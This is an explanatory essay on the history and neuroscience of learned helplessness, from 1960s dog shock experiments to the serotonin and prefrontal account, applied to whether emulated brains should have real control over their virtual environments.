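# Learned helplessness, controllability and the case for giving emulated minds real control over their virtual environments

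## Emulated brains, their virtual worlds and what control means

Learned helplessness is the passivity that follows when an animal or a person goes through unpleasant events they cannot stop. Psychologists discovered it in the 1960s in experiments with dogs. Dogs that received electric shocks they could not stop later sat through shocks they could easily have escaped. Dogs that had stopped the same shocks themselves later escaped without trouble, so the passivity seemed to come from the lack of control. Decades later, neuroscientists working with rats reversed part of this explanation. Passivity now appears to be the brain's unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and what an animal learns is that it has control.

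Whole brain emulation is a newer idea than learned helplessness and is still mostly a plan. Its proponents want to copy a nervous system into software closely enough that the software works as the tissue did. The two subjects are connected because an emulated brain needs a world to perceive and act in, and whoever writes that world decides whether the brain's actions have any effect there.

### What an emulation is

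Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist then at Oxford, pioneered the ethics of brain emulation with a 2014 paper. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes his description of the aim, which is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model of its physiology so faithful that the model's internal causal structure is "essentially the same as the original brain". An ordinary simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

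Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory trace or report that there was none. Similarly, a program trained on footage of helpless rats would sit still because the rats in the footage did. If an emulated rat sat still, its copied circuits would have produced the passivity, so findings about real rats would apply directly to it but not to the program.

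Nobody knows how close the copy has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the ability of connections to change with experience, and the presence of neuromodulators (chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how whole populations of neurons respond). They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they assess its accuracy separately. Modellers still largely leave out neuromodulators, which is a problem here because the rat experiments trace helplessness to a cluster of serotonin neurons.

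No existing model has everything on the shorter list in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*: a wiring diagram, the relevant non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate activity, and wiring that changes with use. Models of the fruit fly brain at least start from the real wiring. The largest human-scale attempt, at Fudan University in 2024, simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time, running on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. Its makers had to guess the connections from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, so by the definitions above the model is only a simulation of something brain-sized.

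### The loop, and who writes it

A biological brain receives signals from a body and sends commands back to it. An emulated brain has no body, so someone has to supply one, and a virtual body in a virtual environment is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this task to that of a cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals the nervous system can use.

For an emulated mouse in a virtual cage, the world program calculates what light reaches the mouse's eyes from where it stands. Another program converts that light into activity in the neurons that would receive signals from a living retina. The brain model then computes what every neuron does next, typically in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. More software translates the resulting motor neuron activity into muscle force, and a physics engine (the kind of program roboticists use to calculate how bodies move and collide) moves the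 legs. The mouse now stands somewhere else, so its eyes receive different light and the cycle repeats.

In a closed loop, what a subject senses depends on what it does, while in an open loop the input is the same whatever the subject does. Someone playing a video game is in a closed loop with the screen, and someone watching a recording of that game sees the same frames in an open loop. An operator could likewise feed an emulated mouse recorded sensory input. Its motor neurons would keep firing, but their commands would not change what it sensed.

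Zanichelli and colleagues set out arguments for and against the view that an emulation needs the loop, and much of the dispute concerns how closely the emulation's body would have to copy the original. One argument for a close copy is that sensory or motor deprivation causes functional deficits, which suggests that a brain needs constant exchange with its body to stay stable. Another is that a person's brain and spinal cord adapt their movements to the length and weight of their own limbs, so those skills might be useless in a standard body. Hormones and metabolites also shape mood and drive, so part of a person's temperament might be lost if the emulation left out the glands.

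The opposing view places memory and personality in the brain and treats hormonal states as temporary. People who lose limbs or hear through an implant remain the same people. The brain also represents the senses and muscles in orderly maps, so an interface could send signals to those maps and read signals from them without the original organs. On this view, a body is adequate if it provides a working feedback loop with the environment, provided the emulated brain can still adapt.

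The evidence from deprivation is indirect because it comes from brains in living bodies, and nobody has run an emulation long enough to see whether it deteriorates. But the two sides disagree mainly about personal identity, which matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive as an emulation and has little bearing on whether a mouse can turn off a noise. Control requires only a functional loop, which even the less demanding side asks for.

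Researchers also have a simpler reason to give a simulated brain a body. In *Experimental and Computational Study on Motor Control and Recovery After Stroke*, a team put a simulated mouse brain into a simulated body to repeat a pulling task that real mice had performed. Without the body, they could not have told whether the neural model could do the task.

Still, researchers can work on brain models for years without connecting one to an environment that responds to it. ZAPBench, which Zanichelli and colleagues count among the field's most advanced benchmarks, gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from a zebrafish larva and scores its predictions for each of more than 70,000 neurons over the next thirty seconds. A model can do well on this test without any environment. Zanichelli and colleagues report that linking models to interactive environments is not yet standard practice.

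The loop is therefore optional, and the operator, meaning whoever runs an emulation and sets its virtual environment, decides every link of it. Physics makes a lever in a real cage move when a rat leans on it, whatever the experimenter intended, but in a virtual cage an action has an effect only if someone has programmed one. The operator chooses which senses get input, how motor activity turns into movement, which objects respond to touch, and whether a noise has an off switch. The operator can also rewrite the brain. Chomanski cites Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states. He also cites a passage in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza ascribe "godlike powers" to the manager of a simulated world, who can cause disasters in it or return to an earlier save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that such a manager also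 has the obligations of a god.

Chomanski puts the same worry in terms of vulnerability. Borrowing a definition from Nicholas Vrousalis, he counts one party as vulnerable to another when the first lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the second, which is free to withhold it. Control over one's surroundings fits this definition if an emulation needs such control to flourish, which depends on what the helplessness research shows. An operator could withhold control without being cruel, for example by running a virtual thunderstorm on a timer because nobody had found time to program a shelter.

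### Whether an emulation would feel anything

Nobody yet knows whether an emulated brain would feel anything. Chomanski reports Tyler Bancroft's argument for taking the possibility seriously, which is that neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a product of the brain, brain cells obey the laws of physics, mathematics can represent physical systems to any precision, and computers can solve the equations. Eric Mandelbaum doubts the underlying theories. If, for example, experience arises from the interchange between electrical and chemical signals, and the particular hardware of neurons is essential to it, then a copy at the level of whole neurons would miss what counts. The answer depends on whether feeling comes only from how a system is organised or also from what it is made of. Most participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) favoured the view that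 digital minds are possible in principle, but their opinions cannot establish whether a given emulated mouse feels a pinch. Behaviour will not settle it either, because a faithful emulation of a person would complain of pain for the same causal reasons as the person, whichever theory is true. Sandberg is more hopeful on this point. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that questioning a human emulation would start to yield "philosophically relevant information".

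Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a rule for how to act while it remains uncertain whether emulations can feel. He calls it the principle of assuming the most, though the abstract uses the term "principle of analogy". BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the key sentence, which says that researchers should allow that an emulation may share the mental life of its original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail comes from the same cruel impulse. The reason for the rule is that wrongly assuming an emulation can feel wastes a little effort, while wrongly assuming it can't could lead a laboratory to cause the kind of suffering that animal research rules exist to prevent, perhaps without ever finding out.

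Evidence can overturn the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gave the examples of electrical activity unlike anything in the real animal, or the counterpart of an epileptic seizure. The principle also carries over any gaps in how the original animal is treated. Laboratory rules place few restrictions on what researchers do to worms and insects, and the first good emulations will probably be of small animals like these.

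Sandberg proposed virtual painkillers, which could work better than real ones because the operator can simply leave out the signals that correspond to pain. In a 2013 talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asked researchers to give their virtual subjects a high quality of life. According to the article, environments like those of the online world Second Life might be too boring and need improvement. Sandberg also lists monotonous surroundings among his worries about human emulations.

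These proposals do not ensure that an emulation has control over its environment. As the Ars Technica article points out, painkillers protect an emulation only if pain is its sole source of suffering. The dogs in the 1960s experiments received equally painful shocks but differed in their control over them. A varied environment can still give an emulation no control, like a richly detailed film that the viewer cannot change. Whether a lack of control harms a subject that feels no pain is a separate question, which the shock experiments alone cannot answer.

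### Control as contingency

Psychologists who study helplessness need a definition of control that does not depend on what the subject thinks. They use contingency, the difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, without the action)

A subject has control over an outcome when this difference is something other than zero for at least one action available to it.

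Suppose a loud noise plays in an emulated person's virtual room, and there is a button on the wall. After a press, the noise ends within ten seconds 90% of the time. Whether the person has control depends on how often the noise ends that quickly without a press. If that also happens 90% of the time, the contingency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the person has no control, though they may well believe otherwise. If it happens only 20% of the time, the contingency is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the person has a good deal of control.

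| | Noise ends after a press | Noise ends without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead button | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Working button | 90% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Backward button | 10% | 60% | −0.5 |

In both the first and second rooms, silence follows ninety of every hundred presses. A subject who always presses sees only how often silence follows a press, so they have to leave the button alone sometimes to find out which room they are in. The last row shows why the definition says "other than zero" and not "greater than zero". A button that prolongs the noise still gives control, because the person can get more silence by not pressing it.

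A simple count can also make a person seem to have control they lack. If the noise stops on a fixed timer, its pitch always drops a few seconds beforehand, and the person habitually presses the button when the pitch drops, then silence will follow presses far more often than it follows other moments. The count will show a large contingency even if the button is disconnected. To avoid this error, the two probabilities must be for the same moment, with and without the press.

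Control in this sense is control over a particular outcome, and it comes in degrees. In a fully open loop, nothing the subject does affects anything it senses. A closed loop does not guarantee control over every outcome. For example, an emulated mouse whose view shifts properly with every turn of its head may still have no way to stop a noise. In the shock experiments, the dogs were in a harness, and the two shocked groups differed only in whether anything a dog did there could stop the shock.

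Uncontrollable shocks cause damage that identical controllable shocks do not. Does this oblige operators to give an emulated brain real control over its virtual world? If so, which brains are owed this control, over which outcomes, and how could an outsider check that it is real?

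## The shock experiments and the first theory of learned helplessness

In the mid-1960s Richard Solomon and his students at the University of Pennsylvania were trying to explain how animals learn to avoid danger. Behaviourists of the time could easily explain escape, because a dog that jumps a barrier to end a shock gets relief as its reward. Avoidance was harder to explain. A dog that jumps at a warning signal prevents the shock, so its only reward is the absence of shock, which also follows eating, sleeping and scratching. Solomon's group proposed that the dog first learns to fear the signal and then jumps to get away from the fear.

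Two of the students, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, planned to test this idea by teaching dogs to fear a signal in one apparatus and to avoid shock in another. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz write in *From Helplessness to Hope* that the plan did not work because dogs that had the fear training first often failed to learn to avoid shock, and many did not even learn to escape it. Leaf and Overmier swapped the order of the two lessons and carried on.

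Martin Seligman, another of Solomon's students, and Steven Maier, from the laboratory next door, thought the dogs' failure was worth studying for its own sake. In Pavlovian fear training, the experimenter delivers signals and shocks on a fixed plan, and nothing the animal does changes either. Seligman and Maier suspected that this lack of control had disabled the dogs.

### Dogs that stopped trying

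Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, first removed the signal and gave only shocks. They strapped each dog into a rubberized cloth hammock with its legs hanging through four holes and secured, held its head between two panels with a yoke across the neck, and taped electrodes to the pads of its hind feet. The standard treatment was 64 five-second shocks of 6 milliamperes, about a minute and a half apart.

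A day later they put the dog in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier, in this case as high as the dog's shoulder. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and if the dog did not jump the barrier within ten seconds, it received a 4.5-milliampere shock through the floor. The shock lasted until the dog jumped or until a minute after the lights had dimmed.

Dogs with no earlier shocks barked, yelped, ran and jumped until they got over the barrier, and they usually crossed faster on each later trial. Dogs from the hammock began in much the same way, but they soon stopped moving, fell silent and took the shock until it ended. They were physically able to jump, and some did between trials. In their long review *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) add that a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often bound across the box when someone opened a door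 at the end of the session.

| Treatment the day before (8 dogs each) | Failures to escape in 80 trials | Dogs that never escaped |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 16 | 1 |
| 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 68 | 5 |
| 640 shocks of half a second | 55 | 4 |
| 64 shocks of half a second | 42 | 3 |
| Paralysis without shock | 13 | 0 |
| Paralysis with 64 shocks of 5 seconds | 47 | 3 |
| 64 shocks of 5 seconds, then a stronger shock in the box | 54 | 2 |

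The last three rows come from tests of two simpler explanations. One was that the dogs had got used to shock and no longer cared enough to jump. To test this, Overmier and Seligman raised the shock in the box to 6.5 milliamperes for one group, and these dogs still failed far more often than previously unshocked dogs. They failed somewhat less often than the dogs that faced the ordinary shock. The difference was not significant, but with eight dogs in a group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

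The other possibility was that the dogs had learned to dull the pain in the hammock by tensing their muscles in some way, and were doing the same in the box instead of jumping. To rule this out, Overmier and Seligman injected dogs with curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles without dulling sensation, and shocked them while keeping them breathing through a tube in the windpipe. These dogs also failed to escape the next day, while dogs that had been paralysed but not shocked escaped normally.

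### The triadic design

These results did not show that lack of control was the cause, because the dogs used for comparison had received no shock at all. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) separated the effect of shock from the effect of being unable to control it, using what psychologists now call the triadic design. It compares animals that can stop an event, animals that get the same event but cannot stop it, and animals that do not get it.

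They put eight dogs in each group. The escape dogs hung in the hammock and received 64 shocks of 6 milliamperes, each of which ended when the dog pressed a panel beside its head, or after 30 seconds if it did not. They all learned to press. The yoked dogs had the same panels, but pressing did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape dogs had needed on average to end the corresponding one, for a total of 226 seconds. After about 30 shocks the yoked dogs typically stopped pressing. The remaining eight dogs stayed out of the hammock. A day later all 24 went into the shuttle box for ten trials.

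| | Mean time to cross | Mean failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape dogs | 27.0 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked dogs | 48.2 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| Unshocked dogs | 25.9 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape dogs did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked, so the shocks alone could not explain the passivity. This result also counted against the idea that the passive dogs had got used to shock, since the escape dogs had had just as much chance to do so.

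Seligman and Maier started with 30 dogs and excluded six. One of these died during the inescapable shocks. Two were escape dogs that never learned to press the panel reliably, and excluding them could have made the group that had control look better. Seligman and Maier replied that one of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box and the other was too ill to test. The reply is weak, because they tested the dog that escaped after 48 hours, and Overmier and Seligman had found that the effect of a single session wears off by then. But the result would hold even if both dogs had been included and had failed the test, since that would make two failures among ten escape dogs, compared with six among eight yoked dogs.

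The design shows that control made the difference, but not which group's learning was responsible. The yoked dogs may have learned that nothing they did mattered, or the escape dogs may have learned something that protected them from the effects of shock. Seligman and Maier chose the first explanation because only the yoked dogs differed from the unshocked ones.

### Protection and recovery

If helplessness comes from learning that action is useless, an animal that has already learned that action works should resist becoming helpless. Seligman and Maier tested this with 27 more dogs in three groups of nine. One group spent ten trials escaping shock in the shuttle box, received 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock the next day, and returned to the box the day after. These dogs escaped about as well as dogs that had only been strapped into the hammock without shock. Dogs that received the inescapable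 shocks without earlier escape training failed far more often. A dog that failed all forty trials took 2,000 seconds of shock. Seligman and his colleagues called the protective effect of the earlier training immunization.

During the inescapable shocks, the immunized dogs also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without the earlier experience. To check that control was responsible, and not just earlier exposure to shock in the box, Seligman and Maier tested nine more dogs whose first shocks in the box ended regardless of what they did. These dogs pressed less and later failed the final test, as unprotected dogs did. Maier and Seligman conceded in their 1976 review that the immunized dogs had practised exactly the jump the final test required, so they could have been relying on a well-learned habit.

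A dog's earlier life may also protect it. Between 1965 and 1969 the researchers gave inescapable shock to about 150 dogs. Roughly a third escaped normally afterwards, the other two thirds failed to learn, and none fell in between. The dogs were mongrels of unknown history, and Maier and Seligman suspected that some had arrived with more experience of control than others. Seligman and Dennis Groves found some support for this in 1970. Dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little opportunity to control anything, became lastingly helpless after small amounts of inescapable shock.

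Seligman, Maier and Geer then tried to reverse the effect in four of the yoked dogs (*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, 1968). Each had sat through 500 seconds of shock in its first ten trials in the box and was still failing to escape a week later. The experimenters removed the barrier, opened a window on the far side and called "Here, boy" during the warning and the shock. One dog began to cross. The other three stayed silent and motionless, so the experimenters tied two long leashes around each dog's neck and dragged it to the safe side whenever a trial began. These dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 such trials before they moved on their own, and pulling them took less and less force. All four dogs then escaped or avoided every shock, even with the barrier back at full height, and still did so five to ten days later.

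The experiment used only four dogs and had no comparison group that experimenters dragged about without ending the shock. The theory still gives a good reason why simply removing the barrier was not enough, because a dog that does not move cannot find out that moving ends the shock.

### The first theory

Over the next few years Maier and Seligman developed these results into a theory. In its 1976 form it comes to four premises.

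1. When an outcome does not depend on what an animal does, the animal can learn that it does not.
2. The animal then expects this to hold in the future, including in new places where it meets the same kind of event.
3. Part of the reason an animal acts to end something unpleasant is that it expects action to help. Without that expectation it tries less.
4. The expectation also makes it harder for the animal to learn that an action works, when one does.

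Learning theorists objected most to the premise that dogs could learn that relief was independent of their actions. They mostly held that animals learn from pairings in time, such as a lever press followed by food. To learn that its actions make no difference, a dog must instead compare the probability of relief when it acts with the probability when it doesn't. Maier and colleagues recall that learning theory had no language of control at the time, and that the idea of tracking both probabilities owed much to Robert Rescorla, who worked in the same laboratory.

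The fourth premise, unlike loss of motivation alone, explains why some shocked dogs did not learn from a successful jump. An untreated dog that jumps the barrier once by luck soon learns to do it every time. About a third of the shocked dogs jumped successfully after a few failures but then went back to sitting through the shock. In the hammock, such a dog might have turned its head just as a shock stopped, then turned it again on other trials to no effect. After 64 shocks like this, it has some reason to treat one successful jump as a coincidence.

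Seligman added to the theory in 1975 by proposing that a painful event first causes fear, which lasts until the animal learns whether it can control the event. The fear then fades if the animal has control and gives way to depression if it does not. However, he and his colleagues had defined helplessness in 1968 as the learning itself. The word did not imply that a dog felt helpless, though they did not rule that out. By this definition, a researcher could find learned helplessness in an emulated dog without determining whether it felt anything.

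The theory's premises do not mention pain, so it also applies to pleasant events. In 1973 Engberg and colleagues let one group of pigeons earn food by pressing a treadle and fed another group regardless of what they did. The pigeons with free food were later the slowest to start pecking a lighted key that came before food. Critics objected that this kind of pecking is largely a reflex, and that the free-fed birds might simply have learned to stand beside the feeder. The following year Welker reversed the tasks, teaching pigeons to peck first and testing them on the treadle, and kept the key there during the test to meet part of this objection. The free-fed birds were again slower, and the gap grew when food required three presses. Getting good things without earning them may therefore also make an animal slower to learn, although these experiments do not show that the pigeons were worse off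 in any other way.

### Noise, buttons and anagrams

Psychologists soon tried the procedure on people. In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) replaced the shock with a 110-decibel tone and recruited 96 psychology students at the University of Portland. Some could stop the tone by pressing a button, others had a button that did nothing, and the rest heard only a brief sample. Hiroto told everyone with a button that there was something they could do to stop the tone, which was false for half of them. All the students then used a human version of the shuttle box, in which sliding a knob to the correct end stopped the tone. The students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had heard only the sample.

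Hiroto did not, however, give the two groups equal amounts of noise. Students with the dead button heard five seconds of it on every trial, while those with the working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds. Both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which makes it less likely that the longer exposure explains the result, but only an experiment that matched the exposure could rule that out.

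Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, matched the noise and also asked how far helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another. They ran four experiments at once, each with three groups of eight students. Two of the experiments used 45 bursts of a 90-decibel tone as the unpleasant experience, and the other two used insoluble puzzles. In the puzzles, students had to work out which feature of a pattern the experimenter had in mind, such as a square border, while the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a schedule fixed in advance. The students then either worked the sliding knob or solved 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order.

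Helplessness appeared in all four combinations, although not on every measure. After inescapable noise, for example, students solved fewer anagrams but were not significantly slower to spot the letter order the anagrams shared. Students who had failed at the puzzles, which were painless, were later slower to learn how to stop a noise, so the effect does not require physical pain, though it may still require that failing is unpleasant.

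In the noise experiments, a comparison group heard the same tones as the students with the dead button and had just as little control over them, but Hiroto and Seligman had told this group only to sit and listen. These students then learned to use the sliding knob in fewer trials than those who had tried and failed to stop the noise. In people, at least, lack of control caused the deficit only when they had tried to gain control and failed.

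Experiments on people raised another problem for the theory, because people form opinions about why they fail. Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976), in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, gave depressed students unsolvable problems. When these students blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence, they did much better on later anagrams. The theory at the time could not explain this, since the problems were equally unsolvable either way.

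Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, identified two gaps in the theory as applied to people. The theory did not distinguish outcomes that nobody can control from outcomes that only some people cannot control. It also did not explain why some people become helpless in one setting for an afternoon while others become helpless in most of their lives for years. In their reformulation, a person who notices a lack of control settles on a cause before coming to expect that the lack of control will continue. The cause may be internal or external to the person, stable or temporary, and global or specific to one situation.

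Suppose someone presses a button to stop a noise and the noise continues. If they conclude that the button is broken, they are blaming an external and specific cause, and they have no reason to expect trouble elsewhere. If they conclude that they are stupid, they are blaming an internal, stable and global cause. Abramson and colleagues would then expect long-lasting helplessness across many situations and a loss of self-esteem. The same lack of control can therefore harm two people to very different degrees. The reformulation is of little use for rats, because they have no obvious way of blaming themselves.

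### Stillness or learning

Learning theorists meanwhile offered explanations that did without expectations. Getting used to shock was no longer a serious explanation for the difference between escape and yoked animals, but several newer ideas were. In 1973 Anisman and Waller argued that freezing becomes an animal's dominant reaction to shock when nothing it does helps. The next year Bracewell and Black suggested that an animal that cannot escape shock learns that keeping still makes it hurt a little less, and later keeps still in the shuttle box. An animal that can escape has no need to learn this. Jay Weiss and his colleagues proposed a chemical cause, in which severe stress that the animal cannot control uses up noradrenaline, a transmitter that the brain needs to produce movement.

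In each of these explanations, the animal fails because it doesn't move enough. Maier and Seligman held that it also has difficulty learning what works. These problems were hard to tell apart because the usual test measured learning by the animal's movement.

By this time the researchers had mostly switched from dogs to rats, which at first seemed immune to helplessness. Rats that had received inescapable shocks crossed a shuttle box as quickly as any others. But running to the other side is close to a reflex in a shocked rat, and untreated rats did it within three seconds on the first trial. When the rats had to run across and back to stop the shock, all the untreated rats learned to do it, but half of the inescapably shocked rats never did.

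Both sides could explain this result. Running twice takes more effort, which would defeat an animal that cannot move properly, but it also makes the connection between running and relief harder to notice. In 1975 Maier and Testa varied the effort and the clarity of the connection separately. They first kept the double run but switched the shock off for one second after the first crossing, which made the connection easier to notice without changing the effort. The previously shocked rats then learned as well as the others. Next they required only a single crossing but delayed the end of the shock by about a second, which made the running easy but the connection hard to notice. The previously shocked rats learned very poorly, though the delay did not impair untreated rats. If the previously shocked rats had simply been unable to move enough, they should have shown the opposite pattern.

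An even more direct test came in the 1980s, when Minor, Jackson and Maier trained rats in a task where they had to hold back a movement to escape. Maier and colleagues report that previously shocked rats kept making the movement and failed to escape. In this task, the helpless animals were the more active ones. Both sides had still identified something real, since animals do often move less after uncontrollable shock. Maier and colleagues describe later evidence that such animals pay less attention to cues from their own actions and more to external cues. They even learn faster than normal animals when a task depends on external cues, so it might be wrong to call their learning simply impaired.

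### What the theory could not explain

Helplessness often disappears quickly, but a learned expectation should last. Overmier and Seligman saw helplessness fade in 1967, when they varied the time between shocking dogs in the hammock and testing them in the box. Dogs tested after 24 hours failed 57 times in 80 trials. Dogs tested after 48 hours failed only 18 times, about as often as unshocked dogs, although nobody had taught them anything in the meantime. The numbers were similar after three and six days.

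The effect can last much longer if the animal has another bad experience. Five of the six yoked dogs that had failed in the shuttle box after one day failed on every trial a week later, and several sessions in the hammock also produced lasting helplessness. Seligman and Maier guessed in 1967 that a temporary emotional state might explain the timing, and that the shuttle box could bring this state back in a dog that had been shocked there. By 1976 they considered the fading an exception found in dogs after a single session, because they had seen rats fail a week after the shocks. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, treat a duration of two to three days as the general rule, and the later neural account links it to serotonin neurons that remain oversensitive for about that long. The 1976 and 2023 accounts may differ because procedures vary considerably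 between laboratories.

The theory was also too narrow. It said that an animal without control would try less and learn less, which covers failed escapes and perhaps unsolved anagrams. But inescapable shock also makes rats eat and drink less, sleep badly, avoid other rats and fight less when attacked. They become afraid more easily, take longer to lose a fear and respond more strongly to opiates such as morphine. All these effects are weaker or absent after equal shocks that the animal can stop, so control matters to all of them. But an expectation that action is useless does not explain why a rat would find morphine more rewarding.

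Lack of control also worsens stomach ulcers, although an early experiment seemed to show the reverse. In 1958 Joseph Brady and colleagues gave four "executive" monkeys a lever that prevented shocks, while four others received the same shocks without a working lever. The executives developed ulcers and died, which suggested that control is a burden. But the experimenters had given the lever to the four monkeys that started pressing first, and these may have been the most easily upset. When Weiss assigned rats to the groups at random, the rats with control had fewer and milder ulcers than their yoked partners, lost less weight and drank more normally.

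## The revised theory: control is what is learned

In 1967 Seligman and Maier attributed helplessness to something the yoked dogs had learned, and they had little reason to ask what the escape dogs might have learned. Baratta and colleagues recall that nobody then knew that bad events had widespread effects on behaviour, so it did not seem odd that shocks an animal could stop left it unharmed. The biomedical database PubMed lists 158 publications from 1967 under "psychological stress" and more than 14,000 from 2022.

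In a 1991 chapter with Minor and Dess, Overmier suggested inverting the theory. Maier and Seligman came to the same view in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) and wrote that their original theory "got it backwards". The revised theory is a causal chain.

1. Prolonged shock excites serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster in the brainstem, whether or not the animal can stop the shock.
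2. These neurons release serotonin in regions that govern fear and escape. For a few days the animal is more fearful and worse at escaping.
3. If something the animal does ends the shock, a circuit that includes the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, detects the contingency.
4. The prefrontal cortex then excites inhibitory neurons in the raphe, which quiet the serotonin neurons. The animal behaves normally afterwards.
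5. The pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the raphe also changes, so that later bad events activate it even when the animal cannot stop them. This is the mechanism of immunization.

On this account, a yoked rat can become helpless without learning anything. A rat with a working wheel would also become helpless if its brain did not detect that the wheel worked.

### Serotonin and passivity

Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado worked out most of this chain, almost entirely in male rats. Each rat sits in a small box with a wheel at the front, and its tail extends from the back with electrodes attached. In *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006), pairs of rats received 100 shocks about a minute apart. One rat could end each shock for both of them by turning its wheel, while its partner's wheel was fixed in place. A quarter turn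 was enough at first, but the experimenters required more as the rat got faster, up to four full turns. If the rat did not end a shock, it stopped after 30 seconds.

The laboratory began with the dorsal raphe nucleus because of where its fibres go. Serotonin from the raphe increases fear in the amygdala and inhibits escape in the dorsal periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. Other fibres go to the dorsal striatum, which animals need to learn which actions work. Overactivity in this one nucleus could therefore cause both the passivity and the exaggerated fear, a combination the first theory had struggled to explain.

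During inescapable shock, serotonin in the raphe rises sharply and stays high for the whole session. During identical shock that the rat can stop, it rises only briefly at the start. The brief rise fits the revised theory, because a rat must receive some shocks to learn that turning the wheel ends them. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) also describes the raphe as responding immediately to both kinds of shock.

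Experiments that interfere with the raphe show that this activity causes the later behaviour. Baratta and colleagues list several ways to prevent helplessness after inescapable shock, including destroying the raphe, quieting its serotonin neurons during the shocks, and quieting them only during the later test. The success of the last method is hard to explain with the first theory, because a rat that has already gone through every shock has had ample opportunity to learn that nothing it does matters. A drug that excites the serotonin neurons also produces the same later behaviour in rats that have received no shock, which is even harder to explain because these rats have had no uncontrollable event to learn from.

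Inescapable shock also leaves the raphe oversensitive. Meeting a juvenile for five minutes is normally a minor event for an adult rat, but after inescapable shock it causes a large release of serotonin in the regions the raphe supplies. This helps explain why helplessness appears in places that look nothing like the one where the animal received the shocks. To account for this, the first theory had to assume that the animal carried an expectation from one place to the other.

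Weiss's earlier proposal about noradrenaline still holds in a modified form, because blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor inside the raphe also prevents the failures to escape and the exaggerated fear. Noradrenaline neurons in another brainstem cluster, the locus coeruleus, may be part of what excites the raphe.

Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, argue that serotonin does not regulate mood in one uniform way. This may explain why too much serotonin causes helplessness even though the most widely prescribed antidepressants raise serotonin levels. The raphe contains distinct groups of neurons with different connections, which affect mood, motivation and responses to stress differently. In the helplessness experiments, the critical serotonin neurons lie in the middle and rear parts of the nucleus, and control makes no measurable difference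 at the front.

### Where the brain detects control

The dorsal raphe is an unlikely place for a rat's brain to work out whether the rat has control. It has only about 30,000 neurons, and it lacks the touch and movement signals it would need to detect whether turning the wheel ends a shock. Maier's laboratory therefore looked for a region that sends the raphe different signals depending on whether the rat can control the shock.

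Several regions excite the raphe during shock, but Baratta and colleagues report that these inputs were equally strong whether or not the rat could stop the shock, so they did not explain why control changed the raphe's response. Inhibition from the medial prefrontal cortex was a better explanation. Nearly all the fibres that reach the raphe directly from the cortex come from this region, and they mostly connect to local neurons that inhibit the serotonin cells. When the prefrontal cortex sends more signals down this pathway, the serotonin neurons fire less.

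In 2009 the laboratory checked whether control activates this pathway. The researchers injected the raphe with a fluorescent tracer, which travelled back along the fibres and marked the prefrontal neurons they came from. They then gave the rats shocks and checked the marked neurons for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Shocks that rats could stop produced more Fos in these neurons than yoked shocks did.

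That result is only a correlation. Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005), in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*, had already tested whether the prefrontal cortex was necessary. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the prefrontal cortex of male rats before the wheel session. Rats with working wheels learned to turn them as quickly as undrugged rats and received no more shock, but controlling the shocks did not protect them. Their raphe neurons were as active as those of yoked rats, and they later failed to escape in the shuttle box and froze more after shock.

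The drug made no difference to yoked rats, and this result is more relevant to the first theory. If yoked rats became helpless because their prefrontal cortex learned that their actions were useless, silencing that region should have protected them. The learning could still have happened in another region.

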